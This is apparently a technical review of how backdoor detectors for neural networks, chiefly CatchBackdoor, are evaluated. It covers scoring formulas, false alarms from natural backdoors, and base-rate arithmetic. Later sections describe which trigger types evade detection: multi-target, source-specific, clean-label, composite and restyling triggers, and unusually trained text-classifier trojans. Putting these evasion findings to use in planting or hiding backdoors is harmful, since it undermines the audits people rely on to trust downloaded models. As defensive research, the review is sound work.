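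Some of the reported scores can't be label-change rates by the published formula. That formula takes the share of altered inputs that receive the most common label, which is always at least 10% because all the models had ten classes. Neural Cleanse scored 0%, 5% and 7% on three of them. Jin and colleagues may have counted only inputs that reached the attacker's real target, which they knew and an auditor would not. If so, CatchBackdoor's high scores remain sound, because the largest share can't be smaller than the target's share. The rivals' low scores would be less informative, since their altered inputs might have concentrated on another label. Alternatively, the scores may be flip rates, in which case a high score wouldn't show that the inputs moved to a single label.

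The scores for ABS lead to a different verdict from the one in the paper's text. ABS scored between 65% and 79% on blending attacks, so it would have flagged all seven networks under CatchBackdoor's threshold. But it fell well short of that threshold on ABE, scoring 19% to 47%, as one might expect of a method that looks for a single responsible neuron.

The 2024 rivals include two methods from TrojAI, the US intelligence research program. TopoTrigger searches for compact triggers of several shapes and colors, then passes their features to a separate neural network trained on known clean and trojaned models to tell the two apart. UNICORN's search also covers triggers other than patches, such as changes to an image's frequencies. Reese and colleagues report that the triggers it recovered worked 95.6% of the time on average across eight attacks. In the CatchBackdoor comparison, UNICORN's rate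 was mostly between 70% and 90%. For BadNets, it was 54.6% when the attacker poisoned 5% of the examples and 78.6% when the attacker poisoned 1%. There is no obvious reason for a method to do so much worse against the more heavily poisoned model, so the lower figure may be a misprint, or the search may have failed on that one model.

Reese and colleagues list another rival, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), among the ways of repairing a model, because it removes neurons that seem to carry the trojan. It isn't a detection method in the usual sense, and it makes no altered inputs, so it is unclear how it could have a label-change rate.

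Several entries in the 2024 tables are N instead of a number, meaning that the method did not detect the trojan. This may only mean that its label-change rate was too low, not that the method itself would have passed the model. The tables also use N inconsistently: ANP has an N for ABE in some of them, but scores of 42.6% and 47.8%, also below the threshold, in another.

In 2021, Jin and colleagues compared methods by their label-change rates "for a fair comparison", because detection rates were close to 100% in most cases. When several methods catch nearly all the trojaned models, the next thing to compare is how many clean models each one wrongly flags, and the label-change rate on trojaned models doesn't measure that. If every clean model scores 20%, for example, a trojaned model that scores 75% is detected just as well as one that scores 90%.

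CatchBackdoor's reported lead over the best rival methods is small. In the experiment with low trojan rates, it had the highest score in seven of ten cases, but in six of those seven it led the next method by 3.2 points or less. If each score comes from 500 inputs, its margin of error is more than 3 points. For the 2021 comparison, Jin and colleagues built their own versions of ABS and Neural Cleanse, which they acknowledged might not fully reproduce the originals.

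### Is this evaluation unusual?

Many of these weaknesses are common in the field. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of critical review), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on trojan defenses from nine leading conferences on AI and security. They did not cover CatchBackdoor, because ECCV is not one of the nine, but the review gives a standard for judging it.

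More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defense, and about 5% reported running time. Most papers did not report how the defense behaves on a clean model. Abad and colleagues also criticize the use of unusual metrics without clear justification, because it makes papers hard to compare.

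By this standard, Jin and colleagues did more than most. They used eleven attacks, including several clean-label ones, while a typical paper uses one to five. They compared more competing methods than usual, reported running times, and tried attacks designed to evade the test. But about 80% of the papers in the review came with code, and CatchBackdoor apparently doesn't. Its main datasets are the easy ones that Abad and colleagues warn about, and the other methods don't use its central metric.

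Abad and colleagues found that how well published defenses worked depended heavily on the dataset. They tested a range of defenses on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet, with four networks and five attacks, which took more than 170 days of computing time. Most of these defenses try to remove or prevent trojans, not detect them in a finished model. Many that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet, where they either left the trojan active or ruined the model's accuracy. Metasift, the only one that worked on ImageNet, cleans the training data before training begins, so it can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model. Abad and colleagues used the default settings for every defense, which they concede probably made some of them look worse than they are.

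They also repeated one experiment ten times, with a BadNets attack on a single type of network. For more than half of the defenses, the attack success rate after the defense varied widely between runs. CatchBackdoor's tables give one percentage for each setting and no measure of spread, so a difference of a few points might disappear if someone retrained the same trojaned model from different starting weights.

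Abad and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that is closer to the auditor's problem. They trojaned ten models for each setting and checked whether Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and a third detector, BAN, could identify them. The detectors found successful BadNets attacks on different kinds of networks but missed successful attacks with Narcissus, a clean-label method. They did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks, and researchers use ResNets most often. So Neural Cleanse works better, at least against patches, than its scores in the CatchBackdoor comparison suggest. As described, this experiment included only trojaned models, so it couldn't measure false alarms either.

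### Testing detectors on hidden models

TrojAI avoided several of these problems by having different people build and test the detectors. As Reese and colleagues describe it, the organizers trained clean and trojaned models for each round and divided them into three sets. They published the first set so that the teams could develop their methods. They kept the second on a government server, where the teams could submit a detector about twice a day and see its score. Since a team could gradually adjust its detector to those scores, the organizers held back a third set to check whether this had happened.

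The organizers also had to change how they scored the detectors. They first used cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident wrong answers, so the teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities, for example by keeping them away from 0 and 1. Reese and colleagues say the program therefore switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. AUC would also have suited the CatchBackdoor comparison, because each method could have ranked models by its own score, such as the anomaly index for Neural Cleanse and the label-change rate for CatchBackdoor.

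The most successful approach overall was trigger inversion, which means working backward from the model to a trigger that would produce the suspicious behavior. CatchBackdoor belongs broadly to this family. Reese and colleagues give the following AUCs for three teams' trigger-inversion methods on image classifiers:

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
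| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

The best results are good but far from perfect. As a rough illustration, if the scores of clean and trojaned models follow two bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUC of 0.91 that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would catch only about 60% of the trojaned ones. The best results came from specialist teams with hundreds of labeled models to learn from, which is a reason to be skeptical when a paper reports that a simple threshold detected everything.

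The other main approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights without running any inputs. It is fast and has done very well on some small models. One team's AUC was 0.99 in a round on malware detectors, but 0.75 on object detectors, which are larger. Reese and colleagues explain that trojans are harder to find in a large network because many tiny changes to the weights can add up to a strong effect. CatchBackdoor doesn't examine weights in this way, but it follows only a few neurons per layer, so it might have similar difficulty with larger networks.

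Reese and colleagues note that trigger inversion assumes a consistent trigger that makes only a small change to the network's internal features, and that it can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same label. It also needs a lot of computing time and careful tuning.

Detectors often did badly on models from a different round, even when the task was still image classification. The organizers ran the detectors submitted to the second, third and fourth rounds on the models from all three. One team's third-round detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on the others. Another team's fourth-round detectors did well in that round but poorly on the earlier models. A third team improved, and by the fourth round some of its detectors also worked well on second-round models and reasonably well on third-round ones. Reese and colleagues count this improvement as a success for the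 program, but it took several rounds of exposure to new kinds of models.

CatchBackdoor may have an advantage here because it needs no training on labeled models and has few settings to adjust. But its threshold came from one set of models, and Odyssey, which also applies a fixed 50% threshold, lost much of its accuracy on TrojAI's models. The published TrojAI models would also be a suitable test for CatchBackdoor because they include clean models and Jin and colleagues did not make them. A researcher would have to fix the program, the seeds and the 50% threshold in advance, and report the largest share for every model without using the known target labels.

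## When does a clean model look trojaned?

The fuzzing test wrongly flags a clean model when most of the fuzzed inputs get the same label. Ordinary training can leave a network with weaknesses that act much like a trojan. The seed inputs or the training data can also favor one label before the auditor alters anything.

### One change that fools most images

A universal perturbation is a single faint pattern that makes a network mislabel most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns for six clean ImageNet networks. They went through a set of 10,000 images one at a time. Whenever the pattern failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest perturbation that would change it, then trimmed the result so that no pixel changed by more than 10 on a scale of about 250. On 50,000 other images, the patterns changed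 78% to 94% of the labels, depending on the network.

These flip rates don't show whether the images moved to one label, but the new labels were unevenly spread. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its altered images received. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster nearly all of them pointed to the same label. The procedure did not target these "dominant labels". The researchers suggested that such labels occupy large regions of the space of images, which is also one explanation for why fuzzed images reach a trojan's target label. If that explanation is right, a clean model with one unusually large region could also fail the test.

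*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) also reports dominant labels on VOC2012, another photograph collection, where images tended to move to related labels, such as from cat to dog. In *FG-UAP*, Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) made stronger patterns that changed 92% to 98% of the labels on six convolutional networks and 83% to 93% on three vision transformers. They connect dominant labels with neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained network to give all images of a class nearly the same features in its last layers. A change that moves one image's features across a boundary will then move those of most other images in the class across it too. Ye and colleagues found that their patterns made the features of different images cluster around one direction, although the method is designed only to move each image's features away from where they started.

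A universal perturbation and a trojan may look alike inside the network. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) measured a network's uncertainty layer by layer on images altered with patterns aimed at a chosen label. With the pattern present, the uncertainty dropped sharply, so the network reached its answer at an earlier layer. The paper attributes this to dominant features in the pattern that override those of the image. A real trigger has much the same effect, so finding that many altered images share influential neurons and a label doesn't prove that somebody planted the behavior.

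It is less clear how often universal perturbations would cause false alarms in CatchBackdoor. The tester makes a separate change for each seed, and these changes may not point in a common direction. A network can also have several dominant labels. If four labels each received 22.5% of the test inputs, the label-change rate would be only 22.5%. One label could pass 50% more easily in a ten-class model, where the inputs are split among fewer labels. However, the clean ten-class models described earlier spread their altered images fairly evenly across labels, though that evidence covers very few models.

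### Triggers nobody planted

Some clean models respond to a small patch just as a trojaned model would. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, call these weaknesses natural backdoors. In a VGG16 network from the official PyTorch collection, they found a patch of about 22×22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, that made the network give the same label to 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The patch was a fifth the size of a planted trigger they used for comparison. In a clean text classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the label of 90% of the film reviews they tested.

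To find such triggers, Tao and colleagues chose a target label and adjusted a candidate change until the model assigned that label to most inputs, penalizing changes that grew too large. They searched 56 models and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Scanners designed for planted trojans found at most 65. The candidates included patches, changes of style and faint patterns over the whole image. One kind of pattern, limited to small changes in the image's frequencies, made 20 models assign a chosen label to 89.4% of inputs on average.

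A test that flagged every model with a natural backdoor would therefore have flagged all 56. CatchBackdoor probably wouldn't, because its fuzzing doesn't target a particular label and may never find the backdoor. Some natural backdoors also affect only one class. If a pattern made a ten-class model label every cat as a bird, the share of balanced seeds labeled as birds would rise only from 10% to 20%.

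Flagging a natural backdoor is a false alarm if the auditor wants to know whether somebody tampered with the model. It is correct if the auditor wants to know whether somebody could exploit the model, since an attacker can use a natural trigger as easily as a planted one. Jin and colleagues leave open whether a natural backdoor counts as a false alarm. They say that a model with a high label-change rate may be trojaned "naturally or manually", but they evaluate the test only on trojans that they planted.

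### Separating planted features from natural ones

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tries to determine whether a model has been tampered with, starting from the observation that natural triggers often contain features of the target class. In one clean ImageNet model, a 25×25 patch resembling the eyes and beak of a junco made the model label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. In a clean model from the TrojAI competition, two classes of artificial traffic sign were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol. ABS found a trigger that looked like the second sign's symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse wrongly reported the model as trojaned.

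EX-RAY is a check that follows a scanner such as ABS. Suppose the scanner has found a trigger that changes the label of class *V* images to *T*. The tester first looks in a late layer for the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the two classes. Swapping these neurons' values between *V* and *T* images must also swap the labels. The tester then does the same with clean *V* images and *V* images carrying the trigger. Each search produces a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that indicate how much of each neuron's value to swap.

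If the trigger is natural, the two masks should select many of the same neurons. The tester can measure this by

overlap = Σ min(*M*₁, *M*₂) / min(Σ*M*₁, Σ*M*₂)

where *M*₁ is the mask for the two classes and *M*₂ is the mask for the trigger. Take *M*₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0). If *M*₂ = (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.4), the smaller values sum to 1.8 and the smaller total is 2.2, so the overlap is 82% and the trigger looks natural. If *M*₂ = (0, 0, 1, 0.2, 1), the overlap is only 9%, which suggests that the trigger works through features that don't normally separate the classes. When the masks overlap too little, the tester also checks whether each one can do the other's job, because a search with few images may find different neurons that have the same effect. The tester treats the model as clean if all the triggers found in it are natural.

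Liu and colleagues tested this on thousands of TrojAI models and a few ImageNet models. They let ABS search for large triggers so that it would miss few trojans but raise many false alarms. The TrojAI rows below cover models with polygon-shaped triggers and all the clean models in each round's published set.

| Models | Trojaned models caught, ABS alone | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | Trojaned models caught, with EX-RAY | Clean models flagged, with EX-RAY |
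|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2 | 92% | 39% | 72% | 3% |
| TrojAI round 3 | 93% | 41% | 79% | 9% |
| TrojAI round 4 | 96% | 70% | 73% | 11% |
| ImageNet | 7 of 7 | 7 of 17 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 17 |

The check removed most of the false alarms, but it also dismissed between a seventh and a quarter of the trojans that ABS had caught in the TrojAI rounds. It still improved the ranking of models on the competition's hidden test sets, raising the AUC from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4. Liu and colleagues had first tuned the settings on the published models.

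Comparing the network's internal values directly worked less well. In one trojaned model, the features of triggered images were closer to those of the target class than in a clean model with a natural trigger. This is a problem for evidence like CatchBackdoor's, which relies on similar neurons being active. An auditor could add EX-RAY's check to CatchBackdoor by comparing seeds with their test inputs, one starting class at a time. An attacker might still evade this check by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class.

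### Noise seeds

Using random noise in place of clean images can produce a false alarm because a network may barely distinguish one noise image from another.

A clean model may look trojaned if the seeds are images of random pixels and its final layer receives only filter outputs averaged over the whole image, as in a ResNet. For a filter that slides over a 32×32 image, the average covers about 1,000 positions, so it varies between noise images only about 1/32 as much as the output at a single position, or somewhat more because neighboring positions share pixels. The averages are therefore nearly the same for every noise image, and the model will probably give most of the images the same label. The 500 seeds then behave more like one seed repeated 500 times, and fuzzing may move them all to the same new label without any trojan. The usual margin of error would greatly understate the uncertainty.

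The experiments described earlier are more reassuring but indirect. Few clean models strongly favored one label when Yu and colleagues used random features or when Ren and Li added noise to every layer, but both methods varied the network's internal values much more than noise images might. Jin and colleagues did fuzz noise images on clean ResNet-20 models, and reported in 2021 that the clean and trojaned models' rates were "rather different". That result covers only one network design and one attack, and the rate for a clean model may have counted only the target label.

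An auditor can reduce the problem by varying the brightness, contrast and coarseness of the noise until the model assigns many different labels to the unaltered seeds.

### Unbalanced training data

A model can also favor a label because its training set contained more examples of that class. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which is lowest on uninformative inputs when the predicted probabilities equal the class frequencies. Suppose one class makes up 12% of the training set and nine others make up about 9.8% each. A model that minimizes this loss would predict those same percentages for every uninformative image. The first class has the highest probability, so every such image would get its label, and the label-change rate would be 100%.

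Real fuzzed images carry some information, and networks can respond to unfamiliar images in ways that have little to do with class frequencies, so the example shows only that a slight imbalance could matter. Jin and colleagues' experiments can't show how much it matters, because one of their main datasets, CIFAR-10, has exactly equal classes and the others are close to balanced.

A model can be unbalanced even when its training classes are the same size. If nearly all the ship photographs in a training set show blue water, the network may learn to label anything blue as a ship. Tao and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors come mainly from the composition of the dataset, and partly from the network's design and training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a natural backdoor between two dissimilar classes is a sign that some feature appears too often in the training images of one of them.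 An auditor who has only the finished model can't inspect the training images to check for such a feature.

### Two hundred models from a public collection

Jin and colleagues tested CatchBackdoor on 100 age classifiers and 100 gender classifiers from the Caffe Model Zoo, a public collection, without knowing whether any were trojaned. They ran five rounds of tests with 1,000 randomly selected images per label, and also ran ABS and Neural Cleanse. Three models stood out with all three methods: age classifiers 2 and 9 and gender classifier 8. Most of the others had low label-change rates, and Jin and colleagues considered them probably safe.

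The survey can't show whether any of these verdicts was right, because there was no ground truth. Jin and colleagues didn't report finding out how the three models were trained or recovering an attacker's trigger. Agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because a natural backdoor can mislead all of them, as the octagon example shows for ABS and Neural Cleanse. Repeating the test five times also adds little evidence, since a weakness in a clean model is still there each time.

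The published formula can't have produced the low rates for gender classifiers because of its two-class limit. Counting label changes differently can also change whether a model is judged trojaned. The table shows three hypothetical gender classifiers, each tested with 1,000 men and 1,000 women whom the model labels correctly before fuzzing.

| What the fuzzing does | Published formula | Flip rate | Largest share of one class moving to the other label |
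|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 700 women and 100 men | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Moves 300 women and 300 men | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Moves 600 women and 600 men | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Only the first model sends most of its inputs to one label, yet it would pass if the survey used flip rates with a 50% threshold. The third model would fail, although its test inputs are evenly divided. A reader can't tell which behavior the suspicious gender classifier showed without knowing the count.

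### How many flagged models are trojaned?

Three alarms among 200 models could easily all be false. A test that flags none of 50 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of about 6%, because the chance of no alarms at that rate is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%. That rate would produce about 12 false alarms in 200 clean models. Even a rate of 1.5% would produce three on average, and a test with that rate would flag none of 50 clean models 47% of the time. The 50 clean models in the threshold study also had ten classes, so their results may not carry over to age and gender classifiers.

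Judging by the survey, the false-alarm rate was probably below 6%. Even if all 200 models were clean and all three alarms were false, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be just under 4%. This assumes the models were independent, which is doubtful if many were trained on the same images or derived from the same original network.

The chance that a flagged model is trojaned also depends on how common trojans are. Suppose 1% of downloaded models are trojaned, and a test is right for 95% of trojaned models and 95% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, it flags 95 of the 100 trojaned models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged models, or about one in six, are trojaned. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates, still assuming the test flags 95% of trojaned models.

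| False-alarm rate | 10% of models trojaned | 1% trojaned | 0.1% trojaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 16% | 2% |
| 1.5% | 88% | 39% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 49% |

Nobody knows which column applies to public collections. Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden trigger found in the wild by January 2026, so the right-hand columns seem more realistic than the left. Justifying the bottom row for CatchBackdoor would take far more evidence than anyone has. A researcher would have to test about 3,000 clean models without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.

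### What to do with a flagged model

An alarm is a reason to investigate the model further, and the auditor can begin by repeating the test with new clean images as seeds, in equal numbers per class if possible. If the rate falls below the threshold, or the most common label changes, the first result probably came from the seeds. If the same label dominates again, the auditor has ruled out an unlucky choice of seeds, but the model may still have a natural weakness rather than a trojan.

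It is more informative to compare the suspect with clean models of the same design, trained for the same task. If the auditor fuzzes 20 such models and the suspect is also clean, it has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. A top score is therefore useful evidence when testing one suspect, but an auditor who tested 200 clean models this way would expect nine or ten to score above all 20 comparison models. If fuzzing also changes the comparison models' predictions mostly to the same label as the suspect's, the cause is more likely to be the training data or the task than a trojan.

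The auditor can also add the suspect's reversed triggers to images and run them through the clean models. A planted trigger should have little effect on a model that never learned it, whereas a pattern that exploits a natural weakness often works on other models too. Ye and colleagues found that a pattern made for VGG16 changed 93% of the labels on VGG19. The clean models have to be similar to the suspect, however, because the same pattern changed at most 25% of the labels on the three vision transformers.

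The auditor can also test whether a reversed trigger works on unseen images by adding one seed's trigger to several hundred new images from other classes and counting how many the model then assigns to the suspect label. In TrojAI's fourth round, the organizers supplied only two to five clean images, down from 10 to 20 in earlier rounds. Liu and colleagues blame this for the high false-alarm rate of ABS in that round, because a scanner can easily find a bogus trigger that works on so few images. Testing on new images would expose many of these bogus triggers. It would not rule out a natural backdoor, since the VGG16 patch worked on nearly the whole validation set.

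These checks are most valuable when they fail for different reasons. If a second test were also right 95% of the time and its errors were independent of the first test's, a model that both tests flagged would have a 78% chance of being trojaned, up from 16% after the first alarm. A second test in which the same natural features can trigger false alarms would raise the probability much less.

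## When does a trojaned model look clean?

CatchBackdoor misses a trojaned model when no label receives more than half of the test inputs. The fuzzing may never imitate the trigger, or it may produce imitations that lead to several labels or work on too few of the seeds. Jin and colleagues restrict their threat model to attacks with one trigger and one target label, so CatchBackdoor will likely miss some attacks outside those limits.

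### Several target labels

Marksman is an attack that lets the attacker choose any label as the target. CatchBackdoor failed to detect it in a VGG19 network trained on TinyImageNet. Jin and colleagues think the many targets create several trojan paths, so the fuzzing has no single path to converge on.

Counting labels could miss a trojan even if the fuzzing worked perfectly. If the seeds split evenly between two target labels, each label would receive 50% of the test inputs, which doesn't exceed the threshold. With 200 equally likely targets, each would receive 0.5%, the even spread expected from a clean model. Several triggers that all lead to the same label should interfere less with detection, because the formula depends only on the final labels, not on how the inputs reached them.

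Two rival methods, UNICORN and TopoTrigger, did exceed the 50% threshold on the Marksman model, with scores of 56.2% and 54.0%. This may be because a search that aims at one label at a time isn't affected by the split. But neither score is far above the threshold, and both are weak evidence without clean models for comparison.

The count should fail just as completely on all-to-all attacks, because they would leave each of ten balanced labels with about 10% of the test inputs. But Jin and colleagues report rates between 62.0% and 89.2% for these attacks. The table compares some of these rates with those for the same attacks in the main experiment, where each trojan had one target.

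| Attack | AlexNet, one target | AlexNet, all-to-all | VGG16, one target | VGG16, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.6% | 89.2% | 90.2% | 85.6% |
| Hidden Trigger | 70.8% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 74.6% |
| Adversarial backdoor embedding | 83.0% | 65.8% | 79.0% | 62.0% |

With balanced seeds, the published formula can produce these all-to-all figures only if the fuzzing sent most images to a single label, which isn't how the trojan behaves. Jin and colleagues must have used some other count. It may have been the flip rate, which can be just as high for a clean model, or the number of inputs that reached the label the attack assigned to their class, but an auditor doesn't know that assignment.

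Third, they may have computed a separate rate for each starting class, which would fit their comment that the test identifies a trojan path for each class. An auditor could do the same. If nearly all the 3s become 4s and nearly all the 4s become 5s, a table of old and new labels will show the pattern clearly, even though each label's total stays near 10%.

Such a table would need its own threshold. With 50 seeds per class and new labels drawn at random from the other nine, the most common new label would typically receive just under 20% of the seeds. In a clean model this share could be much higher, because altered cat images may tend to be labeled as dogs. The all-to-all experiment included no clean models, so its results can't be used to set the threshold.

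*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared several other tests on all-to-all attacks, using triggers that varied from image to image. One of them, ABS, caught 99% of the single-target trojans on CIFAR-100 and 97% on TinyImageNet, but none of the all-to-all trojans on either dataset. In traffic-sign classifiers, however, ABS caught about 99% of the all-to-all trojans.

### Triggers that work on only some classes

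A source-specific trojan responds to its trigger only in images of classes the attacker chooses. The trigger might make the model label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign but leave its labels for all other signs unchanged. Such a trojan has a single target label, but few seeds can reach it, so its effect on the count is almost the opposite of an all-to-all attack's.

Suppose a ten-class model has a trojan that turns only 0s into 9s, and we test it on 500 balanced seeds with fuzzing that imitates the trigger perfectly. All 50 of the 0s become 9s, and the 50 seeds that started as 9s stay there, so the label-change rate is 100/500, or 20%. If the fuzzing also scatters all the other seeds evenly over the labels they didn't start with, the original 9s leave and about 44 other seeds become 9s. The rate is then about 19%, and the model passes in both cases.

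More generally, if the trojan works on *g* of *m* balanced classes, the fuzzing moves a share *r* of their seeds to the target, and the other seeds keep their labels, then

LCR = (1 + *g* × *r*) / *m*

With ten classes, the rate exceeds 50% only if the trojan works on at least five of them, even when *r* is 100%. When *r* is 80%, it has to work on at least six. For a trojan with one source class in a model with 43 classes, the rate can't exceed 4.7%.

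CatchBackdoor's fuzzing may cope with these trojans better than its count does, because each seed gets its own change. Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that works on every image, and Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FreeEagle*, found that this makes it nearly useless against source-specific trojans. They trained thousands of models and set each method's threshold on 30% of them so that it wrongly flagged no more than 5% of the clean ones. They then measured detection on the rest. These are the shares of trojaned models that four methods caught when the trigger was a small patch:

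| Test | CIFAR-10, all classes respond | CIFAR-10, source-specific | 20 ImageNet classes, all respond | 20 ImageNet classes, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 90% | 7% | 75% | 0% |
| ABS | 37% | 56% | 67% | 43% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning, adapted for detection | 90% | 62% | 99% | 31% |
| FreeEagle | 98% | 71% | 99% | 74% |

ABS did better on the source-specific trojans in CIFAR-10 but worse on those in the other three datasets. Fu and colleagues explain the general decline by saying that the trigger has to override the features of only a few classes, so it has a smaller effect on the network.

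FreeEagle needs no images at all. The tester cuts the network at a middle layer and works only with the later part. For each class, the tester uses gradients to construct artificial values for that layer which the later part confidently assigns to the class. The tester then records the small probabilities that the network gives to the other labels. In a trojaned model, the target label should receive unusually high probabilities from the source classes. After averaging each label's probabilities, the tester computes

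anomaly score = (largest average − *Q*₃) / (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁)

where *Q*₁ and *Q*₃ are the first and third quartiles of the averages. If the averages for ten labels are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 20 thousandths, the quartiles are 2 and 4 and the score is 8. If the largest average were 6 instead of 20, the score would be 1, which is about normal for a clean model of color photographs. An unusually low score also counts as suspicious, because similar classes such as cats and dogs have high averages even in clean models, and a modest trojan alongside them can pull the score down.

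Zhang and colleagues retested FreeEagle and found that it caught 66% to 74% of source-specific patch trojans on four datasets with between 10 and 43 classes. It caught only 5% on CIFAR-100 and none on TinyImageNet. It also caught none of the TinyImageNet models whose patch worked on every class, so the source-specific trigger can't be the only reason it failed there. Fu and colleagues, who developed FreeEagle, had found that it improved as the number of classes grew, but they tested it on no more than 43.

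Zhang and colleagues' test detected between 93% and 100% of the source-specific patch trojans, including all of those on the two larger datasets. It measures how much of one class's internal features the tester has to mix into another's before the label changes. In a source-specific trojan, the source class's label changes after unusually little mixing, so the tester can look for a class whose label changes easily rather than a label that many inputs change to. Zhang and colleagues designed the test and chose its settings for each dataset, so their results may be optimistic.

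Jin and colleagues don't report a clear test of source-specific trojans. They describe the TinyImageNet attacks as "one-to-one", which may simply mean one trigger and one target. If it means one source class and one target, seeds drawn evenly from the 200 classes could produce a label-change rate of only about 1%, far below the reported rates. The results would then raise the same doubts about the seeds and the spread of the trojan as the vision transformer results do.

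An auditor could again tabulate the results by starting class. If fifty 0s all became 9s while images from the other classes changed to a variety of labels, the pattern would be easy to see. But ten classes give 90 possible pairs of old and new labels, and at least one pair may look striking by chance or because the two classes are alike. The auditor would also need many seeds per class, whereas Jin and colleagues ask for as few as one.

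### Triggers that resemble ordinary features

CatchBackdoor works best if the trigger activates neurons that clean images don't. Clean-label attacks make this less likely. Their poisoned images really belong to the target class, so the network may learn the trigger as another feature of that class.

CatchBackdoor still flagged the clean-label trojans in the main experiment, but by a smaller margin. For Hidden Trigger, label-change rates on the seven networks ranged from 70.6% to 76.8%, compared with around 90% for BadNets. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that another scanner, K-Arm, did better on two other clean-label attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Sleeper Agent, especially on LeNet-4 and AlexNet. For Sleeper Agent on LeNet-4, K-Arm scored 86.8% and CatchBackdoor scored 82.0%.

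Jin and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the fuzzing settling on a misleading path, which is plausible. If the trojan uses much the same neurons as genuine images of the target class, nothing in particular steers the fuzzing toward those neurons rather than those of any other class. However, they didn't check where the fuzzing of these models went wrong, and they leave the problem to future work.

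The difficulty also varies with the dataset, so a result for one clean-label attack on one dataset doesn't reliably predict results for other attacks or datasets. Zhang and colleagues tested other detectors on Narcissus, a clean-label attack that Neural Cleanse missed in an earlier comparison. Neural Cleanse again did poorly on three datasets, detecting only about 6% of the trojaned models, but it detected 86% on traffic signs. ABS detected 98% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on handwritten digits.

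Some attackers use an ordinary feature of the scene as the trigger. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a model labels sheep correctly except when they stand in a green meadow. Of the trojaned models with this kind of trigger, FreeEagle detected 62%, ABS 31% and Neural Cleanse none. Composite triggers combine features of two normal classes, such as a car and a frog in the same image. Of the models with composite triggers, adversarial neuron pruning detected 90%, FreeEagle 86%, ABS 16% and Neural Cleanse none.

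Jin and colleagues tested neither kind. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that exhaustive fuzzing quickly requires too much computation for complex, composite triggers. CatchBackdoor follows gradients instead of searching exhaustively, but it still has to excite the right combination of features. Exciting only the neurons for "car" would probably produce the label "car", and the tester would see no sign of the trojan.

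Reese and colleagues likewise report that trigger-reconstruction methods can work poorly when the trigger is indistinguishable from patterns in clean data. It is even unclear what would count as success for such a trigger, because the reconstructed pattern would resemble the natural backdoors found in clean models.

### Weak signals inside the network

The tester follows only the neurons with the largest contributions. If the trojan's neurons barely stand out, the tester may follow the wrong ones.

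This could explain why the deep feature space trojan (DFST), the attack that restyles the whole image, had low rates of 61.4% on AlexNet, 60.8% on ResNet-20, 54.8% on VGG16 and 56.6% on VGG19. Each figure appears to be an average over 50 models. Jin and colleagues report that the test detected all the trojaned models, but they don't report how much the rates varied. If the VGG16 models' rates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, about one in six would fall below the 50% threshold.

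DFST was also hard to detect with other methods. Neural Cleanse failed on all four networks, and UNICORN scored between 51.4% and 63.2%. On VGG16, TopoTrigger scored 60.2%, slightly better than CatchBackdoor.

Label-change rates were also lower on deep networks, averaging around 76% on VGG19. Jin and colleagues attribute this to redundant neurons, and a rough calculation shows why redundancy would matter. Many of VGG19's layers have 512 filters, and the tester follows three in each. If the trojan's effect in one layer is spread evenly over 50 filters, the tester can directly excite at most three of them, or 6%.

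The strength of the signal also depends on how the attacker trained the model, and standard benchmarks may cover too narrow a range of training conditions. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) studied this for text classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They tested two detectors that reconstruct trigger phrases and one that looks for statistical signs in the weights. On models from a TrojAI round, the detectors caught between 69% and 81% of the trojans. Yan and colleagues then trained their own trojaned models, varying how strongly the training fitted each model to the poisoned examples.

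Training more intensively than usual made trojans harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector, and so did training less intensively. In one case, a detector's accuracy on trojaned models fell from 100% to 0%. The trojans still worked, so a detector's score on typical models doesn't show how well it would detect equally effective trojans that were trained differently.

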